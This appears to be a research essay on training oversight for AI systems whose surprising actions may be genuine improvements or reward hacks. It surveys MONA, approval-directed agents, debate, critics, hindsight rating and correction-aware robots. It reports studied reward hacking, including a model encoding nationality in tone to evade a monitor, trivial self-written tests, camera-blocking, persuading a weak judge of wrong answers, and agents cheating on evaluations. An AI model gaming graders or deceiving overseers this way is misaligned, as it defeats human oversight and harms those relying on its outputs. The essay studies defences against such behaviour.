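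Developers usually train a model to copy worked solutions first, but the DeepSeek-R1 researchers skipped this stage because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) adds that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them.

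During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME math contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. It also wrote longer chains of reasoning, checked its work more and tried alternative approaches, although the reward did not specifically target these behaviors.

Human writing still influenced R1-Zero. Its base model had learned from web pages that contained a lot of math and code, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. Training also included a weak KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, which the researchers replaced every 400 steps. The result shows that a reward doesn't have to favor human-like steps, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to reason this well without human text.

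Training for the next version, R1, did start with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a more human style. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, according to Nature Asia (2025). It also went through other extra stages of training, so the score doesn't show whether the examples helped or hurt.

### The cost of readable reasoning

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. To discourage this in R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They compared training with and without this reward and found that it caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance," but they kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

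This is a deviation penalty, since a correct argument doesn't become wrong when it switches languages. If a correct answer earns 1, reasoning with 30% of its words in the other language loses 0.3, so mixing that much raises the model's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. The measured drop in performance suggests mixing helped a little. The penalty lets an overseer who speaks one language follow the reasoning and look for mistakes.

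The researchers didn't use learned reward models for reasoning problems because they had found that models exploit them during long training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that they also found it hard to grade steps, because they struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

DeepSeek still needed a reward model based on preferences for questions without a checkable answer. It used this model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. For helpfulness, DeepSeek applied the reward model only to the final summary, which reduced its effect on the reasoning.

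### When a good result is a trick

A strategy that no overseer expected may be a real improvement, or it may exploit a flaw in the grader. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. They argue that the agent can distinguish this from a solution the user would welcome only if it understands what the user intended. A KL penalty guards against such exploits but also holds back real improvements.

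In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) documented a case of reward hacking that developed during training. A language model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalized any mention of nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text.

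The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A model that ignored nationality could therefore be right at most about 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exceeded that limit, although its penalties for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but called the same income and expenses worrying when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

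In another experiment, a model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen.

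Such behavior also occurs outside small experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents worked together for days to get cheating counted as success and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Grading steps doesn't automatically solve this problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it's often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so graders have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can also learn to exploit a trained step grader. In the loan experiment, the model's first step had its own grader, and the model satisfied that grader while setting up the second step.

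### Approval-directed agents

Some safety researchers would reward only actions that the overseer can endorse in advance. Paul Christiano proposed an early version called approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection."

Christiano worried about the alternative, an agent that pursues its own goal. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* warns that if such agents become as smart as people, their goals may shape the future as much as ours do. An overseer who tried to prevent this by judging outcomes might have to evaluate every possible consequence of an action. Judging the next action is easier, and the overseer can correct a bad one before the agent builds on it.

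Approval measures error as the overseer judges it, rather than deviation from what the overseer would do. An overseer can approve of an action they would not have taken or even thought of. In Christiano's block-stacking example, an overseer would approve of the slow robot that a KL penalty rules out.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a training method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

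$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}].$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

$$r(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

The overseer gives this approval, $r^A$, without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

In a small simulated world, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 with every move. A camera is supposed to end the task after one box goes in, but the agent can block the camera with the other box and then push both into the hole. If this takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses 0.2 but gains 1 from the second box. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the later gain to the move that blocked the camera, so the agent learns to do this.

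With MONA, that move incurs a penalty of 0.01 and earns little approval, because the overseer sees no reason for it. The agent learns to push in one box and stop. This works as long as the overseer doesn't approve the move as useful, even if it doesn't realize the move is an attempt to cheat.

The other two experiments used the same rewards for both methods, but MONA didn't let the reward for the second step affect what the model learned about the first. In the loan task, the MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. In the programming task, it passed fewer of its own tests than the ordinary model, but its code did better on the hidden tests. These tasks were designed to make cheating over two steps worthwhile, so they show that MONA can prevent such cheating but don't measure how often it would matter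 elsewhere.

The approval must not depend on the outcome. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The model soon went back to hiding nationality in its tone because this helped the fixed copy score well.

MONA also can't stop cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that lists the expected test answers. It could also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

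### The limit of the overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA could prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand. They write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Suppose Move 37 wins 55% of games and the expected move wins 50%, but the overseer estimates that Move 37 wins only 45%. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favor Move 37 after enough games, but MONA would favor the expected move however many games AlphaGo played, unless the overseer's estimate changed.

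MONA gives up less performance than imitation does. People can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves, so an agent trained with MONA could outperform its overseer. But if the overseer can't see why an action is good, the action's real value has no effect on training.

As with a deviation penalty, whether the protection is worth the lost improvements depends on how often surprising successes are tricks and how much harm those tricks do. With a grader like Lean and a carefully written theorem, almost none would be tricks, so there would be little reason to give up the improvements. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They developed it for future systems whose tricks people may be unable to detect.

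They also suggest extending the overseer's foresight with a commissioned research team or a prediction market where people bet on how useful an action will be. AI critics and debates could also help the overseer see an action's merits. An agent could then learn any strategy whose value the better-informed overseer recognizes, including some that would surprise an ordinary expert.

This help can bring back the original problem. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. An overseer who relied on the market would then approve the trick without understanding it. The overseer needs to know why an action will succeed as well as how likely it is to succeed.

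The trainer can also let an agent learn from the real rewards of the next few steps and use approval only for what comes later. In the simulated world with the boxes, this helped when the overseer's estimates were poor. With the right number of steps, the agent did the task well and left the camera alone, but with too many, it again learned to block the camera.

An agent could also explain its action before the overseer decides, but this helps only if the overseer can check the explanation. In the physics disputes, the experts accepted the AI's answers after finding the errors in their own solutions, so an overseer can come to endorse a result they first thought was wrong. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also give an agent more chances to win approval for a bad action.

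## How an overseer can test a surprising action

An overseer often has to judge a surprising action without a proof checker or a final score. A test can help, but how much the result should change the overseer's mind depends on how often good actions pass and how often bad ones do.

Suppose 70% of a system's unfamiliar actions are wrong, as in the first section's worked example, and a test correctly classifies 90% of wrong actions and 90% of good ones. Out of 100 unfamiliar actions, 66 fail the test, of which 63 are wrong and 3 are good. A failed test therefore raises the chance of error from 70% to about 95%. The other 34 pass, and 7 of them are wrong, so a passed test lowers the chance to about 21%.

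Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for any test:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{good})}.$$

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence. For a failed test in this example, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Now suppose the test is to ask the overseer whether the action looks sound. The overseer again rejects 90% of the wrong actions, but also 88% of the good ones, because both kinds look strange. The strength of a rejection is 0.9/0.88, or about 1.02. A rejection therefore raises the chance of error only from 70% to 70.5%, and an approval lowers it to 66%. The two tests would look equally good if judged only by how many errors they catch.

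Asking the same overseer again, or another with the same blind spots, adds little or no evidence. Formal proofs and the braking simulations used in driving avoid this problem because their results don't depend on what the overseer expected. For most actions, no test is that decisive, so the overseer has to find other independent evidence.

### Unfamiliar or dangerous

An overseer with limited time also has to decide which actions to examine. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot decide when to call for help, using separate estimates of how unfamiliar and how dangerous its situation is.

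They estimate novelty by training several policies on different random samples of a person's demonstrations and measuring how much the policies' chosen actions vary. The policies mostly agree in states like those in the demonstrations, but tend to disagree in states unlike any of them, because they have had no common example to learn from.

To estimate risk, they train a network to predict the robot's chance of reaching its goal, with later success counting for less. If $\hat Q_G(s,a)$ is that prediction, then

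$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat Q_G(s,a).$$

The robot calls the person if either its novelty score or its risk score exceeds that score's own threshold. A single threshold on a combined score would let one offset the other. For example, a robot threading a ring over a peg may have seen many demonstrations of that moment and still be likely to wedge the ring against the side. The low novelty of that state shouldn't cancel its high risk.

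Hoque and colleagues also reject measuring risk by how much the robot's action differs from the person's. A large difference may not matter while a gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

They tested the method on the ring task in simulation. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either measure cut this to 49. SafeDAgger, an earlier method that calls for help when it predicts a large difference between the two actions, succeeded in 24, no more than plain copying. Letting the person decide when to step in led to 57 successes. However, the full method collected about twice as many human actions per episode as that approach (43.6 compared with 20.3), which may explain part of its lead.

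The risk estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar states, because the network has learned only from states that the robot or the person visited. Hoque and colleagues' method therefore calls the person whenever novelty is high, regardless of the risk estimate. The method can't recognize a surprising action as safe. It can only call the person, whose actions the robot then learns to copy.

Discounting the chance of success also makes slow methods look dangerous. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a method that always succeeds after 100 steps has a risk of 0.63, while one that succeeds half the time after 20 steps has a risk of 0.59. The thresholds are also relative. In the experiments, each threshold was set at the level that 1% of past states exceeded, so a robot likely to fail in 10% of states would call for help in only the worst of them.

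### Judging after the outcome

People who can't predict an action's result may still recognize a good result when they see it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who judges the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and a chatbot can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating. In RLHS, a language model first simulates what the customer buys and whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the rater sees this before rating. Exaggerating the product's qualities no longer raises the chatbot's rating, because its claims don't change the simulated product.

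Language models played the customers and raters during training. Afterward, 200 people shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product fit | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
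| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people couldn't tell which chatbot had served them better. Liang and colleagues tested bad advice that looked good, but not good advice that looked bad. Hindsight should help people judge that kind of advice too, as it did with AlphaGo's Move 37.

Simulating the outcome won't help if the simulation is wrong about the surprising action. A model trained on records of what people do may predict that an untried approach will fail, which would reproduce the overseer's own beliefs. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages. A rater who approves of whatever turns out well may also approve of a trick, as in the MONA loan experiment.

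In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the overseer compares pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, starting with clips one step long. Once the agent chooses single steps well, the clips grow to two steps, then three. The later steps in each clip come from policies trained on shorter clips, so the overseer sees each first step followed by competent behavior.

Suppose a sacrifice loses 1 point now and wins 3 points two moves later. A one-move clip shows a loss of 1 point, and a three-move clip shows a net gain of 2. The overseer can prefer the three-move clip without understanding the strategy.

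In a small simulated garden, the overseer's own approach watered about 2 dry plants per episode. After 1,000 comparisons at each clip length from one to four steps, the agent scored nearly as high as an agent trained directly on the reward, which watered more than 5. The overseer was a program that never misjudged a clip, so the result shows what the training method can do under ideal conditions. The method fails when the benefit comes after the longest clip ends. At 1,000 comparisons per length, extending the clips to the hundred moves needed to show the benefit of Move 37 would take 100,000 comparisons.

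### Debate and critics

An overseer can also get independent evidence by having someone argue against their first impression. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge may just follow the better speaker, so the important measure is whether judges become more accurate, not how often they change their minds.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured this with 507 people and several AI judges. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was right in half of the cases.

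| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a true belief | Debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | Debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |

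Debate moved people toward the truth on balance, while one-sided advice didn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern with claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after one-sided advice. But Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whatever belief the researchers had given it. A judge that starts out believing that unfamiliar actions are wrong could likewise become more convinced of it.

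The gain for people also started from an accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on both good and bad actions provides evidence with a strength of about 1.4. In the opening example, that judge's rejection would raise the chance of error from 70% to 76%, and an approval would lower it to 63%. With the weighted vote, the figures would be 81% and 55%. Debate makes these judges more useful, but a single verdict is still weak evidence.

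Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. One AI model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved a combined accuracy score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it. This pattern is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings.

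A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so a trainer can skip the later rounds of argument. The benefit came mainly from catching wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. A critic may therefore do more to keep judges from accepting wrong answers than to help them accept surprising answers that are correct.

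Even a weak judge may be able to follow a critique. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts when it critiqued answers. Agreement can be high simply because one verdict is nearly always right, so the figure doesn't show that such a judge would recognize a rare exception.

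None of these debaters had been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both a solver of math problems and a critic, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's verdicts were the main reward, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

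This worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critiques, to up to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. A judge who rejects almost every answer provides no evidence about which ones are wrong. The drawback of a limit is that a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needs. Limiting the length of a defense of an unusual method would have the same drawback.

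Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that it also accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. A clear style therefore helps an overseer only if the developer knows which prover wrote the solution. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers.

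### Corrections as evidence

A trainer can also test the correction itself by checking how well it fits the overseer's other decisions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that treats each order as evidence about what a person wants. The paper assumes that the person gives order $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's value to the person. A larger $\beta$ means the person makes more mistakes.

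With $\beta=2$, the value Milli and colleagues use in their simulations, a person choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 orders the better one 62% of the time, so a robot that always obeys averages 0.62 per decision. A robot that has learned the person's preferences from many orders can take the better action every time and average 1, which is 0.38 more. They prove that with a correct model of the person, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake.

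The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models included only some of the relevant features could do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models included all the relevant features and some irrelevant ones still did better than obedient robots. A designer who isn't sure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

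A robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing something. Suppose it scores actions on two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the person gives the features, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one. If the person keeps ordering the middle one, no weights would explain that preference. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and check how many fit its model. If too few did, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

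But the model treats human mistakes as random, while an overseer's dislike of unfamiliar actions is systematic. If familiarity is one of the robot's features, the robot will conclude that the overseer values familiarity, and will avoid unfamiliar actions even when nobody is correcting it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply a similar check to each correction. A person pushes a robot arm while it carries a cup, and the robot tries to work out what the person wants. It compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about in the same way. Its confidence in its own explanation is

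$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest one, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is a constant. Here a high $\beta$ means that the correction makes sense to the robot, the reverse of its meaning in the previous paper.

In an example with $k=\lambda=1$, the robot knows only about the cup's distance from the table, and the person's push has a squared size of 4. If the person pushes almost straight down, the squared size of the gentlest equivalent might be 3.9, which gives a confidence of 5. If the person twists the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly, that squared size might be 1. The confidence then falls to about 0.17, and the robot changes its estimate of the person's wishes very little.

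In demonstrations with a seven-jointed arm, this robot and one with a fixed level of confidence both learned the correct weight of 1.0 when people pushed the cup toward the table. When people tried to keep the cup upright, which neither robot had a feature for, the fixed-confidence robot drew false conclusions about the table and began to oscillate. The other robot learned almost nothing from the pushes and moved smoothly, but it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

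This check works less well as the robot's model becomes more flexible. A robot with hundreds of features can find some explanation for almost any single push and treat the rest as noise. Bobu and colleagues expect that it would take many varied corrections to show that no explanation fits them all.

The robot in one paper obeys unexplained input, and the robot in the other does not learn from it. A robot can do both by letting someone push its arm aside without concluding that it should avoid the same movement tomorrow. Similarly, an AI system in training would comply with the correction at the time, but the correction would not count toward its penalties.

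### Recording "unsure"

To withhold a correction, an overseer needs a third label, "unsure", besides "right" and "wrong". When the overseer gives an action this label, the trainer leaves the model's likelihood of taking it unchanged and sends the case for a second check.

In the next table, the overseer applies two tests to each of the 100 unfamiliar actions from the opening example. Each test is right 90% of the time, and the two tests' errors are independent.

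| Result | Wrong actions | Good actions | Chance of error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both tests | 56.7 | 0.3 | 99.5% | Wrong |
| Passes one test | 12.6 | 5.4 | 70% | Unsure |
| Passes both tests | 0.7 | 24.3 | 3% | Right |

With one test and two labels, the trainer would penalize 3 good actions and accept 7 wrong ones. With two tests and three labels, both numbers fall by 90%, but 18 actions remain undecided. For those, the two results cancel out, so their chance of error is still 70%.

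People's confidence can also guide the choice of label. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which people were at least 75 out of 100 confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. At a threshold of 85, only 27.6% of the verdicts were left, and 25.0% of those were still wrong. An overseer who finds an unfamiliar action obviously mistaken will never mark it "unsure". A trainer could therefore apply the "unsure" label automatically, even if the overseer doesn't choose it, when a state is unfamiliar by a measure like ThriftyDAgger's and nobody has tested the action.

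An overseer who doesn't know which of two actions is better shouldn't record a tie. In Frye and Feige's method, the overseer can answer "either" when two actions are equally good, and the training loss then pushes their probabilities toward equality. If the overseer gave that answer out of ignorance, an action that the policy takes once in 10,000 times would become much more common. The overseer can also answer "neither" when both actions are too dangerous, and the agent then proposes two new ones.

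If the "unsure" label never carries a penalty, the system also has an incentive to make its errors hard to judge. If a clear error loses 1 point and an obscure version of the same error is marked "unsure" and loses nothing, training will favor the obscure version. The trainer can remove this incentive by sending a random tenth of the "unsure" cases to a thorough check and deducting 10 points for each confirmed error. An obscure error then loses 1 point on average, the same as a clear one. But if the thorough check wrongly rejects 10% of good actions, each good action marked "unsure" loses 0.1 points on average. If the checker shares the first overseer's habits and rejects 88% of good actions, the average loss is 0.88 points, which restores nearly all of the original penalty for being unfamiliar.
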